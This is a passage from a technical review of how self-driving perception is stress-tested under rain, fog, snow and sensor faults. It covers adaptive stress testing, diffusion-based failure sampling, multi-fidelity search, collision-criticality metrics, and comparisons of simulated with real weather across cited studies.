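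A sweep also includes the runs needed to find out what caused a failure. In clear daylight, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the detectors reached the required confidence only within 13.55 metres. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, they reached it at about 12.55 metres, and with cloud, rain, fog and darkness combined, at 11 to 12 metres. All three detections came far too late. The ambulance caused most of the delay and the weather added only a metre or two, so a tester who saw only the rainy-night failure might have blamed the rain.

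The test is too lenient in rain because the limit of 25.55 metres applies to a dry road. With Vassilev and colleagues' formula and a one-second reaction time, the car needs 25.84 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet. Detectors that recognise the sign from 30 metres away in the rain would pass, although the car could not stop in time. The car also keeps the same speed whatever the detectors report, so the test is effectively open loop even though it runs in a simulator.

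### A driving model that explains itself

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested a vision-language-action model, a newer kind of system that plans a path directly from camera images and explains its plan in words. They ran the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo R1 open loop on 1,996 recorded scenes, with disturbances fixed at four levels of pixel noise, two of brightness and two of fog.

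On average, the disturbances made the planned path only a little less accurate. Its mean error over the next 6.4 seconds rose from 2.00 metres on clean images to 2.09 in heavy fog and 2.30 with the strongest noise. But the model's explanation changed in 34% of the scenes in heavy fog and in 53% with the strongest noise. In one example, adding noise changed the explanation from keeping distance from the vehicle ahead to nothing needing attention.

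The planned path shifted by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed, and by 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. These figures combine the shifts at all 64 points of the path into one distance, so they correspond to roughly 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point. A shift of 2.7 metres is most of a lane's width.

A search could start from a scene in which the model follows another car and look for the mildest disturbance that makes it overlook that car. The eight fixed settings can't show how mild that disturbance is or whether a short one would be enough. But a search would be slow, because the model takes 8 to 15 seconds per output on a data-centre graphics processor. At 10 seconds per output, 2,000 runs of 20 steps on a single scene would take more than four and a half days.

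### From sweeps to searches

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) provides both approaches in one tool for testing driver-assistance systems in simulators. Its simpler mode is a sweep that increases the strength of each image disturbance until the car fails or the disturbance reaches the highest of five levels. This gives a rough threshold for each disturbance.

The other mode uses a genetic algorithm to search over the type and strength of the disturbance and the number and sharpness of bends in the road. It could therefore find a blur that is harmless on a straight road but makes the car leave its lane in a bend. The default settings allow up to 7,500 test runs of 30 seconds each. Leonhard and colleagues do not report how many more failures this mode finds than the simpler one.

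A genetic algorithm works best if neighbouring values have similar effects, but types of disturbance, like the random seeds in AST, have no natural order. Leonhard and colleagues therefore used 2,450 simulated drives to rank 49 disturbances by how badly they affected a driving network. The ranking is based on a single network, so another system may need a different ranking.

The disturbances also have a sensible upper limit. Three people increased the strength of each static effect until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive, and the tool's maximum is just below that point. A limit like this would have ruled out the 100% fog in which Apollo stopped, so any remaining failure would occur in conditions a person could still handle.

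The tool simulates raindrops that stay on the lens from one image to the next and slide across it. But each test keeps the same type and strength of disturbance throughout, and no test has an assigned probability. To turn this into adaptive stress testing (AST), a tester would need a search that varies the strength during a drive and scores each change by how likely it is.

### When the lidar can correct the camera

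Many self-driving cars combine camera and lidar data, so one sensor may make up for errors in the other. Tian and colleagues tested how far this works in Apollo, using a genetic algorithm to vary the details of each fault, such as the length, angle and transparency of rain streaks on the lens. The algorithm favoured faults that brought the car closer to a collision or further from the path it took without the fault. For each type of fault, they used 100 traffic scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times.

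| Fault | Average violations, camera | Average violations, lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted sensor | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Displaced sensor | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Rain on the sensor | 10.2 | 85.8 (rain, snow, mist and mud as one fault) |
| Snow on the sensor | 22.6 | (included above) |
| Mist on the sensor | 0.2 | (included above) |

Apollo coped with a tilted camera because the lidar still provided correct distances, but the camera could not correct a tilted lidar in the same way. Mist on the lens softened the image but left the outlines of objects intact, while snow blocked parts of the view. When a change in colour balance turned the image reddish, Apollo misclassified a green light as red and stopped. It drove through a yellow light that it had misclassified as green when the image turned yellowish.

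Simulated fog that affected both sensors caused only 0.3 violations on average, even though a car stranded at a traffic light it couldn't read would have counted as a violation. This seems to conflict with the result of Cho and Behl, whose agent used fog to stop Apollo. The most likely explanation is that their agent used the densest fog available, though the versions of Apollo and the simulators may also have differed. A fog test result therefore means little without the visibility used in the test.

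With the same number of tests, the search found more violations than choosing fault settings at random, which missed some types of harmful camera fault altogether. Random settings were enough to show that every type of lidar fault could be dangerous, so the search mattered most for the camera, where fewer settings cause problems. The search did not account for how likely a fault is, so a lidar knocked out of position counted as much as a few raindrops.

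In their tests on a real vehicle, Tian and colleagues used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered parts of the lens with paper or confetti, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a strong lamp at both sensors. About 60% of the failures with a covered lens recurred, as did about 80% of those with a misaligned lidar and 92% of those with strong light. They did not test the vehicle with rain or snow, so their weather results come only from simulation.

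## When does a perception error cause a collision?

In the open-loop rain experiments, losing track of a car counted as a failure wherever the car was. For a collision to occur, the vehicle must also need to brake or steer to avoid that car, and the software must find it again too late for the vehicle to react.

### How long can a car go unseen?

Suppose a vehicle drives at 50 km/h towards a stationary car 50 metres ahead. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, here 3.6 seconds. A second measure, the required deceleration, is the constant braking that would just prevent the impact. For an object that keeps its speed, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate it as

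a = v² / (2 · (R − v · t))

where v is the closing speed, R is the gap and t is the reaction time, which they set to 0.3 seconds.

| Detector misses the car for | Gap when it reappears | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 3.6 s | 2.1 m/s² |
| 1 s | 36 m | 2.6 s | 3.0 m/s² |
| 2 s | 22 m | 1.6 s | 5.3 m/s² |
| 3 s | 8 m | 0.6 s | 23 m/s² |

Kaul and colleagues treat decelerations of up to 2 m/s² as comfortable and those above 6 m/s² as emergency braking, and they put the physical limit at about 10 m/s². Missing the car for one second therefore makes little difference. A two-second miss requires hard braking, and after three seconds braking can no longer prevent a crash. But if the car were 100 metres away at the start, the same three-second miss would require a deceleration of only 1.8 m/s².

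*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) shows what can happen when no tracker estimates a car's position while it is undetected. On a simulated highway, the car ahead went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds, and the controller treated it as a new object when it was detected again. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. A tracker would probably have prevented many of these collisions. But if the tracker assumes a constant speed and the undetected car brakes at 6 m/s², the estimated position is off by 3 metres after one second and 12 metres after two.

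Slow software has much the same effect as a missed detection. Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) note in *ADPerf* that a system receiving ten lidar sweeps a second must drop any sweep that takes more than 100 milliseconds to process. Their test tool changed fewer than 670 points per sweep so that the detector reported extra objects. This increased the average processing time by up to 11.5 milliseconds, and the dropped sweeps led to significant errors in the predicted paths of other vehicles. False points from rain or fog could presumably slow a detector in the same way.

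### Most missed objects need no reaction

A standard detection score gives the same penalty for missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as for missing a car 10 metres ahead. Kaul and colleagues calculated how much braking or steering each error would require in recorded traffic. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the study's thresholds for a critical error.

One of the examined systems uses AB3DMOT, the tracker from the rain study. On nuScenes it missed 3,252 cars for at least part of the time, and 696 of these misses were critical, meaning they would have required braking at 4 m/s² or more. This count greatly overstates the number of dangerous misses because the calculation ignores lanes and includes oncoming traffic. Roughly 90% of the critical misses on nuScenes were cars outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. If that share holds for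 AB3DMOT, only about 70 of the 3,252 missed cars were both critical and in the vehicle's path.

In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimate the collision rate by multiplying the rate of dangerous perception errors by the share of driving time in which such an error could cause a crash. They took that share from drone recordings of German motorways, counting the moments when the car ahead was braking or the time to collision was under five seconds. These made up 19.9% of driving time.

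The multiplication assumes that errors and dangerous moments are independent. In heavy rain they may well not be, since the same downpour can hide a car and make its driver brake. Oboril and colleagues also count every frame as a new error, so one miss of 500 frames counts the same as 100 misses of five frames, although the long one is far more dangerous. The effect is large in their own example. The PointPillars detector made three severe misses in 1.4 hours of recordings, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting frames gives one severe crash every 0.4 hours, while counting misses would give one every 2.3 hours. (Both figures are worst cases, because they assume that every missed car is standing still and that the vehicle drives at the speed limit.)

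In closed-loop tests, imperfect detection seldom ends in a crash. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested several ways of running a detector on 155 simulated routes, three times each. With each method, 2 to 8 of the 465 drives had a preventable collision. The risk also depends on the type of error. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a vehicle crossing an intersection without traffic lights. Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom objects and delays each significantly increased the odds of a collision. A linear drift in perceived positions brought vehicles closer together but did not significantly increase those odds.

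Phantom objects cause a different kind of harm by making the vehicle brake unnecessarily. Kaul and colleagues found one that persisted for 19 seconds. The braking it required never exceeded 1.6 m/s² but added up to a speed loss of 26 km/h. Such braking can cause a severe crash only if another vehicle is following closely. Oboril and colleagues calculated that a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h is that dangerous only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away.

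A missed detection is harder to interpret in an end-to-end system. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the internal signals of one such planner, UniAD, still carried information about vehicles that its detector had missed, so the planner may still respond to a vehicle it failed to detect.

### Disturbing the sensor or the list of objects

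A closed-loop search can disturb either the raw sensor data or the positions that the planner receives. Disturbing raw data is more faithful and can include a weather model, but the simulator must then produce a point cloud or an image at every step and run the perception software on it. The search must also handle thousands of values whose joint probability is unknown.

The simulator already stores the position of every object, so the tester can instead add an error to a nearby car's position and pass the result to the planner. This takes little compute because it needs only a few numbers per step and no perception software. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports that the CARLA simulator can run ten times faster than real time in this mode because it does not have to render anything.

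A test that adds errors directly to the planner's input doesn't simulate weather, even if its settings are named after it. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose among settings such as "fog" and "rain". Their program converts each setting into errors in perceived position, lane offset and speed, which they describe as a stand-in for degraded perception. A collision under the "fog" setting shows how the planner handles errors of that size, but not whether fog would produce them.

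As a compromise, Moss and colleagues first run the perception software on simulated sensor data and record how far its estimates are from the truth. They then train a neural network to predict the probability of each error from the vehicles' positions and speeds, so that errors can grow with distance, for example. The search draws its disturbances from this network without running the perception software. After the search, they run the software on the new situations the search reached and repeat the cycle. If the simulated sensor data contained rain, the learned errors would reflect it.

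This is still mostly a plan. Moss and colleagues tested the network only on noise they had added themselves, which it recovered well. The learned probability depends only on the current positions and speeds, so the model would greatly underestimate the probability of errors that persist, such as a car staying hidden for two seconds or a drop staying on a lidar's window.

The driving experiments used simple driving formulas, which failed easily. At a pedestrian crossing, random noise caused a collision in 18.9% of runs, and tree search caused one in 69.7%. For highway merging, the rates were 0.16% and 10.1%.

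### A cheap failure as a guide to a costly one

Disturbing sensor data is more practical if most of the search for collisions runs in a simulator that needs little compute. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first find a collision in such a simulator and then adapt it to a high-fidelity one.

The perception experiment uses a pedestrian crossing much like the one in the comparison of tree search and deep reinforcement learning. The faster simulator again adds errors directly to the car's measurements, while the slower one simulates a lidar with 30 beams spread over 180 degrees. The software uses the beams to build an occupancy grid, a map of small cells, and estimates whether each cell is occupied and how fast its contents are moving. At every step, the search sets the pedestrian's acceleration and a single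 noise value, which the simulator adds to the distance measured by every beam that hits an object. The pedestrian therefore appears too near or too far, but the simulator never removes a beam's echo or adds false points in empty air.

A failure found in the low-fidelity simulator is a list of disturbances that ends in a collision. In the high-fidelity simulator, a neural network starts ten steps before the end of this run and learns to cause a collision from there. Each time it succeeds, the starting point moves back four steps, until training covers the whole run. This method, called the backward algorithm, turns one hard search into a series of short ones. The network can depart from the original disturbances, so it can find a collision in the high-fidelity simulator even when those disturbances no longer cause one.

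Some failures found in the low-fidelity simulator have no counterpart in the high-fidelity one. Koren and colleagues call a failure spurious if it occurs only because the simulation is inaccurate. They limit the number of training rounds at each starting point, and if the starting point moves back five times in a row without a collision, they reject the failure as spurious. Rejection usually takes little computation because the first attempts cover only the last few steps of the run.

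They tried the method on four differences between simulators:

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Cheap steps | Costly steps, direct search | Costly steps, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 |
| Values rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 |
| No tracker | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 |
| No lidar or occupancy grid | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 |

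The guided search needed less than 5% as many computationally intensive steps in the lidar experiment. In the other three experiments, reusing the network trained in the simulator that required less computation reduced the number further, to 2,750 in the tracker experiment. Reusing the network sometimes failed to find any collision in other trials, and it was impossible with the lidar because the disturbances had a different format.

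In the tracker experiment, the guided search needed 26,200 fewer steps in the slow simulator but used 112,000 steps in the fast one, so it saves time overall only if a fast step takes less than about a quarter as long as a slow one. Industrial simulators are slow enough to meet this condition easily. In a trial on NVIDIA's DriveSim, the guided search found a collision in 4,060 steps over ten hours, or about nine seconds per step. At that speed, the 135,000 steps of the direct search with the lidar would take two weeks.

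The lidar experiment is better evidence about computing time than about perception. The search began with a guiding failure whose noise was set to zero, so that collision depended on the pedestrian's movements. Koren and colleagues don't report how much lidar noise the final failure contained. The lidar is also very coarse. If its 30 beams are evenly spaced, they are 6 degrees apart, and a person half a metre wide can stand between two of them until the car is within 5 metres. The gaps between the beams could then cause a collision even without noise.

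All the reported experiments ended with a collision in the high-fidelity simulator, so they don't show how often the rejection rule discards a spurious failure, or a genuine one by mistake. Koren and colleagues also warn that a search guided by low-fidelity failures may miss those that only the high-fidelity simulator can produce. This is a serious limitation for perception because a ghost object in the occupancy grid, for instance, has no equivalent in a simulator without a grid.

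### A commercial truck and a merging vehicle

The most demanding driving software in this line of work is the planner that Warner and colleagues tested in 2026 with Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. The planner generates many candidate paths, ranks them by a hierarchy of rules and optimises the chosen one for safety and comfort. It also has separate safety overrides. In the test, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane on a simulated highway.

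At each step, the error in the nearest vehicle's perceived position comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation that grows with distance:

- along the road: 0.02 · x + 1 metres
- across the road: 0.00625 · y + 0.2 metres

where x and y are the distances to the vehicle in each direction. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. About a third of the errors are then larger than the 2 metres that counted as a tracking failure in the rain study.

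Warner and colleagues treat the distribution of these errors as a specification rather than measuring it on a real sensor. They argue that a truck whose sensors are at least this accurate should be at least as safe as in the simulation. That argument accounts for the size of the errors but not how long they last. A small error that always points the same way could be worse than a larger one that changes direction at every step.

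| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood of the collisions | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, so its true collision rate under this noise is probably below 0.15%. A simple traffic-following formula collided in 40.1% of random runs, so the test was not easy. The commercial planner seems to cope because random errors largely cancel out over time. To mislead it, the errors have to be in the same direction for many steps. The chance that 20 independent errors in a row all exceed one standard deviation in the same chosen direction is about 10⁻¹⁶, so no practical number of random runs would produce such a sequence.

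AST and diffusion-based sampling each used 1,000 training runs before the 300 runs in the table. Even counting training, both needed fewer runs and less computing time than random testing. AST took about 14 hours in total and diffusion-based sampling about 17, compared with 26 for random testing.

### Sampling failures instead of looking for the best one

Diffusion-based failure sampling aims to produce failures in proportion to their likelihood. In the three-step tracker example, the most likely failure accounted for 18% of the total failure probability. A perfect sampler would return that failure 18% of the time and one of the other ten failure sequences the rest of the time. A perfect AST search would always return the most likely failure.

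The sampler is a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. In training, the network sees examples with more and more noise added and learns to reverse the process, so that it can later turn pure noise into a new example. Here, each example is a sequence of disturbances. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train it in rounds:

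1. Draw random sequences from the disturbance model, simulate each one and record how close it came to a failure. In the truck study, this is the smallest distance to the nearest vehicle.
2. Train the network on these sequences together with their distances, so that a tester can request a sequence for a particular distance.
3. Set a threshold that separates the most dangerous runs from the rest. For the truck, these were the closest 30%.
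4. Request new sequences with distances between the threshold and a collision, simulate them and record the distances they really produce.
5. Tighten the threshold using the new runs, retrain the network on the dangerous sequences collected so far and repeat until the threshold reaches a collision.

The first sequences come from the disturbance model, so the network starts with ordinary noise and moves gradually towards dangerous noise. This probably explains why the truck collisions it found were so much more likely than those AST found.

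Delecki and colleagues compared the two methods on problems small enough to solve by brute force. For an automatic system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, they collected 1,000 true failures from ten million random runs and checked how many were close to a failure generated by each method. Diffusion-based sampling covered 98% of them and AST 0.2%, although 41% of the AST runs ended in a failure. In a simulated moon landing, 91% of AST runs ended in a failure, but they covered only 3% of the true failures, compared with 88% for diffusion-based sampling. The random runs for the moon landing would have taken 520 days on a single processor core.

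Only 3.1% of the sampler's runs for the truck ended in a failure, compared with about two thirds in the F-16 and moon-landing tests. Delecki and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 simulations per problem, while Warner and colleagues could run only 1,000 for training. The truck sampler had probably not finished learning, and nine collisions are too few to tell how varied the truck's failures are.

A diffusion model can also miss whole groups of failures if its training examples contain too few of them. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), an unbalanced training set made the model miss collisions with vehicles from some of the roads at a junction, and the solution was to train a separate model for each scenario. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, instead train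 one model for any starting position of the traffic at a four-way intersection.

### One pattern behind hundreds of collisions

The reward helps to explain why AST's collisions, about 284 in 300 runs, nearly all followed the same pattern. Once the network finds a pattern of noise that causes a collision, training makes that pattern more frequent, and the network tries others less often. The 284 collisions are therefore close to a single finding. A diffusion model learns to imitate a whole collection of dangerous sequences, so its training favors keeping a second kind of failure that training on a reward could drop.

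Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis to describe that finding. Each failure is a long list of position errors, two per time step. The analysis calculates the average list and then finds the few combinations of errors, called components, in which the failures differ most from that average. A clustering algorithm sorts the failures into groups with similar components. Warner and colleagues converted each group back into position errors to get a typical noise pattern, which they call an "eigenfailure".

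Warner and colleagues found three groups, but that number deserves some caution because the clustering algorithm (K-means) always returns as many groups as the user requests. The first three components also explained only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road, so much of that noise had no simple shared structure. Still, replaying the typical patterns caused collisions in every scenario tested, so the patterns contain enough of the original noise to make the truck fail.

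The patterns also show that, for a collision to occur, the truck has to perceive the merging vehicle too far to the left, presumably because the vehicle then seems not to have entered the truck's lane yet. This seems to conflict with Warner and colleagues' conclusion that errors along the road matter more than errors across it, which they infer from the larger variation in the errors along the road. If a collision requires a particular error, all the failures should share that error, so it should vary less between them.

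AST also pushed the perceived position to the right before pushing it left. Warner and colleagues consider the first push unnecessary and attribute it to the learning method. They may be right, but in a similar search that steered a taxiing aircraft off its taxiway, some failures depended on a first push in the opposite direction. Replaying the truck's pattern without the rightward push would show whether that push contributes anything.

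The same trained network then disturbed cut-ins with a target distance 5 metres shorter or longer than in training. All 100 runs at each distance ended in a collision, so the failure does not depend on one exact arrangement of vehicles. But the study does not test whether a real sensor would produce such errors. It also reports no random runs at the new distances, so the shorter cut-in may have been more dangerous to begin with.

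### Could the truck have stopped?

Warner and colleagues tried to distinguish the planner's mistakes from situations in which it could not have prevented a collision. They calculated time to collision and required deceleration for the 300 runs with diffusion-based sampling. The time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds in 19 of these runs, of which nine ended in a collision and ten were near misses.

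A collision counted as physically unavoidable if the required deceleration exceeded 7 m/s², the hardest the truck can brake. Four of the nine collisions met this condition. The other five were attributed to the planner, because the truck could still have stopped.

This test can label a collision "unavoidable" even when earlier braking would have prevented it. The required deceleration grows without limit as the gap shrinks towards zero, so it will eventually exceed 7 m/s² if a driver brakes too late. In the example of the stationary car, missing the car for three seconds raises the required deceleration to 23 m/s², although gentle braking would have been enough at the start. The truck crossed its limit an average of only 0.23 seconds before impact, but the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds an average of 2.24 seconds before impact. At least some of the four collisions may therefore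 have been avoidable at that earlier point.

The same property of the formula makes the five planner failures puzzling. In a straightforward rear-end collision, the required deceleration should pass 7 m/s² just before contact unless the vehicles are moving at nearly the same speed. If it never did, the vehicles may have touched side to side, and braking is a poor measure of what the truck should have done in that case. Kaul and colleagues therefore also calculate the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear. In one of their examples, avoiding an undetected car ahead would have required braking at the physical limit, but a gentle lane change would have been enough.

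Whether the planner is to blame is also debatable. It acted on a false position, and braking for a vehicle that seems to be in another lane would itself be a mistake. The five collisions are planner failures only if a good planner should tolerate this much noise, for example by averaging positions over a longer time or keeping a larger margin from a merging vehicle.

Replaying each collision with the noise switched off partway through would give a clearer answer. If the truck still crashes when it receives correct positions from three seconds before impact onward, this planner could no longer avoid the collision by that point. If correct positions in the last second prevent the crash, the planner needed at most one second of accurate perception to avoid it.

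## How realistic are the simulated disturbances?

In the rain experiments by Delecki and colleagues, every failure depends on which lidar points LISA removed, moved or added. If real rain would not disturb the points in that way, the failure is spurious. Researchers check simulated weather in three ways:

- The *signal test* compares simulated data with measurements, such as the number of lidar points or the strength of the echoes.
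- The *degradation test* compares how much worse a detector performs in simulated weather and in real weather.
- The *training test* checks whether a detector trained on simulated weather performs better in real weather.

The degradation test matters most for stress testing, because testers use the simulation to predict when software will fail. Most weather simulators are built to produce training data, so their developers tend to report the training test.

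Passing one test of realism is little evidence that a simulated disturbance would pass the others. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusted its artificial rain and snow until a few image statistics fell within the range of real photographs. It notes that this checks appearance, not whether the models that do best in simulated weather also do best in real weather.

### LISA against real rain

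Kilic and colleagues ran the training test on the Waymo Open Dataset, which includes recordings made in real rain. They trained three detectors on clear scans, retrained them with simulated rain and tested every version on the real rain. The simulated rain came from the same three simulators as in their KITTI tests: LISA, Goodin's rain model and the adapted fog model by Bijelic. The scores are average precision for vehicles:

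| Detector | Clear training only | Retrained with LISA | Retrained with Goodin | Retrained with Bijelic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 40.0 | 45.7 | 37.7 | 42.1 |
| Part-A² | 48.5 | 50.8 | 34.5 | 44.0 |
| PV-RCNN | 42.2 | 45.0 | 46.7 | 42.7 |

LISA improved all three detectors by 2.3 to 5.7 points, so it passes the training test on this dataset. Goodin's model made two detectors worse but gave PV-RCNN its best result.

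The same study contains the numbers for a degradation test. These detectors had seen only clear weather in training:

| Detector | Score in clear weather | Loss in real rain | Loss with LISA | Loss with Goodin | Loss with Bijelic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 58.4 | 18.4 | 29.5 | 47.8 | 7.6 |
| Part-A² | 64.1 | 15.6 | 32.3 | 52.2 | 5.3 |
| PV-RCNN | 63.9 | 21.7 | 28.5 | 52.1 | 6.5 |

LISA's simulated rain reduces the detectors' performance 1.3 to 2.1 times as much as real rain did. For SECOND and Part-A², the adapted fog model is closer to the real loss, although it understates it. LISA also reverses the order of the detectors. PV-RCNN lost the most performance in real rain but the least in LISA's, and the opposite was true of Part-A². A developer who used LISA to choose the detector least affected by rain would therefore have picked the wrong one.

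The PV-RCNN results show why the training test can't replace the degradation test. Goodin's model exaggerates the effect of rain on this detector by a factor of 2.4, yet training with it helped more than training with LISA. Hard examples probably teach a detector to manage with fewer points, whatever removed them. Conversely, a perfectly accurate simulation of a downpour that erases a car from the scan would give a detector nothing to learn from.

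### How fair is the comparison?

The clear and rainy recordings show different streets, so some of the loss attributed to real rain may come from differences in traffic. Kilic and colleagues say a rigorous comparison would need the same objects in the same positions in clear weather and in real rain, and that no public dataset offered this.

The simulated rain may also have been heavier than the rain in the Waymo recordings. Kilic's team drew rain rates from an exponential distribution with a parameter of 0.05, which implies a mean of 20 mm/h. The study doesn't report a rain rate for the recordings, but 20 mm/h is a lot of rain. Xia and colleagues collected more than 10,000 one-minute rainfall samples over a year in Zhengzhou, China, and the rates ranged from 0 to 20 mm/h. LISA might look much less exaggerated if it simulated the rain rate in the recordings.

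A third problem is the labels. People who label real recordings usually work from the lidar points, so if rain has erased a distant car, they may not label it, and the detector isn't penalized for missing it. Simulated rain keeps the labels from the clear scan, so every erased car counts as a miss. The Waymo scores fit this explanation. The dataset's harder difficulty level adds objects with very few lidar points, which lowers SECOND's score from 58.4 to 51.5 in clear weather but only from 40.0 to 39.4 in real rain. The rainy recordings seem to contain few such labelled objects. Real rain may therefore do more damage than the table shows.

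Real rain also varies a great deal. In *WILD SAM*, Khatounabadi, Lu and Radha (2026) tested detectors on recordings that Michigan State University made in different seasons. PV-RCNN++, a successor to PV-RCNN, scored 65.3 for cars in summer and 20.9 in rain, a loss of 44 points. LISA's losses of about 30 points don't look excessive by comparison. A degradation test therefore has to match the rain rate, the sensor and the scenes to be very informative.

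Khatounabadi and colleagues also repeated the training test, with LISA set to 5 mm/h. Adding its simulated rain to the training data lowered PV-RCNN++'s average score in real rain from 21.4 to 20.2, so LISA's benefit in rain did not carry over to this dataset. Adding simulated snow raised the score of another detector, Voxel-RCNN, in real snow from 24.3 to 32.0, mostly from gains on pedestrians. They report different detectors for rain and snow, so the contrast may not be entirely due to the weather.

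Their full method adds real, automatically labelled recordings to the simulated ones. In rain tests, training on snow raised Voxel-RCNN's score for cars by 4.4 points, while training on rain raised it by only 1.8. Since training on snow can improve detection in rain more than training on rain does, such improvements are weak evidence that a simulation resembles the weather it is meant to reproduce.

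All of these scores are averages over many scans with randomly placed drops. A stress test searches up to 2,000 runs for the rare one in which the drops' positions cause perception to fail. A simulator could reproduce the average effect of rain and still be wrong about those rare cases, which none of these comparisons cover.

### Real and simulated snow and fog in Beijing

In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for the degradation test. In the winter of 2023–24 they drove about 700 kilometres in Beijing with a camera, an 80-beam lidar and two radars, and labelled more than 10,000 frames. They then applied four published sets of simulated disturbances to recordings made in normal weather. The dataset covers snow and fog but not rain, so it can't be used to directly check the simulated rain that Delecki and colleagues used.

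The lidar detector was PointPillars, the same type as in the rain experiments, and the camera detector was SMOKE, which estimates three-dimensional boxes from a single image. Both learned only from undisturbed data. The table gives average precision for cars of medium difficulty, with one number for each simulator:

| Condition | Lidar, real | Lidar, simulated | Camera, real | Camera, simulated |
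|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 54.05 | 15.09, 25.59, 33.20 | 25.22 | 21.81, 23.06, 31.42, 38.78 |
| Moderate snow | 58.23 | 18.58, 22.74, 33.20 | 9.09 | 15.35, 16.41, 22.38, 38.78 |
| Fog | 37.63 | 24.42, 24.42, 24.42 | 7.9 | 22.69, 29.89, 30.59, 38.78 |

At face value, simulated snow lowers the lidar detector's score much more than real snow does, and simulated fog lowers the camera detector's score much less than real fog. Wang and colleagues call a simulation good if the detector's score is within 30% of its score in real weather. None of the nine lidar results in the table meets that standard. For the camera, three of the four simulators meet it in light snow, but none does in moderate snow or fog.

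But some of these numbers are probably scores on undisturbed data. The camera-only detector scores 38.78 for one simulator in every condition, and for all four simulators when the lidar is misaligned. Misalignment can't affect a detector that doesn't use lidar, so 38.78 must be its score on undisturbed images. Likewise, the lidar score of 33.20 appears for two strengths of snow, for bright light and for a tunnel. It is very likely the score on undisturbed point clouds, and the simulator that produced it for snow seems to have left the lidar data unchanged.

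If so, PointPillars did better in real snow (54.05 and 58.23) than in clear weather (33.20). Snow might help a little, since Yang and Bos also found that heavier snowfall made cars easier to detect. But the scenes must also matter, because the same detector scored 67.39 in real tunnels, where no snow falls, about twice its apparent score in clear weather. Cars in a tunnel or on a snowy road may be closer or less hidden than those in the clear recordings.

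The gap between 54.05 and 15.09 does not measure how much a simulator exaggerates snow. The simulated losses are more meaningful because each simulator started from the same clear recordings. In light snow, the two simulators that changed the point clouds lowered the score from 33.20, one to 25.59 and the other to 15.09. The second loss is more than twice the first, so at least one of the simulators must be quite inaccurate.

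The camera results are more informative, and they suggest that simulated snow is too mild for cameras. In real moderate snow, the camera detector's score fell from 38.78 to 9.09, even though the snowy scenes seem to have been easier for the lidar detector than the clear ones. The three simulators that altered the images lowered the camera detector's score only to between 15.35 and 22.38. The fog results support the same conclusion. However, darkness could also explain the larger drop in real snow, because about 40% of the real recordings were made at night and the snowy ones may include an unusually large share of these.

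The lidar results for fog are less reliable. The three simulated scores are identical, probably because Wang and colleagues used the same fog model for all three sets. The real score of 37.63 also appears for a different detector that combines lidar and camera. In a later experiment with PointPillars trained on simulated data, they report 24.42 for both real and simulated fog. The same score appears in the table above, where the detector had different training. At least some of these numbers look like copying errors, so the match between real and simulated fog should not count as evidence.

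*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for cameras. Models' performance on artificially degraded images correlated very strongly with their performance on real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. This supports using simulated disturbances to rank models. But a model that is good in general will tend to score well on both sets, so the correlation doesn't show that a model fails at the same fog density in both. A stress test that looks for the mildest harmful fog needs the simulated density to be right.

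### Can a neural network learn the weather?

Newer simulators learn part of the weather's effect from recordings. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) first uses LISA to remove points and add false ones. A neural network then adjusts the strength of each echo based on the distance, the angle at which the beam meets the surface, and the reflectance of the material. During training, a second network classifies scans as real or generated, and a penalty keeps the generated echoes close to the values calculated from the Beer–Lambert law.

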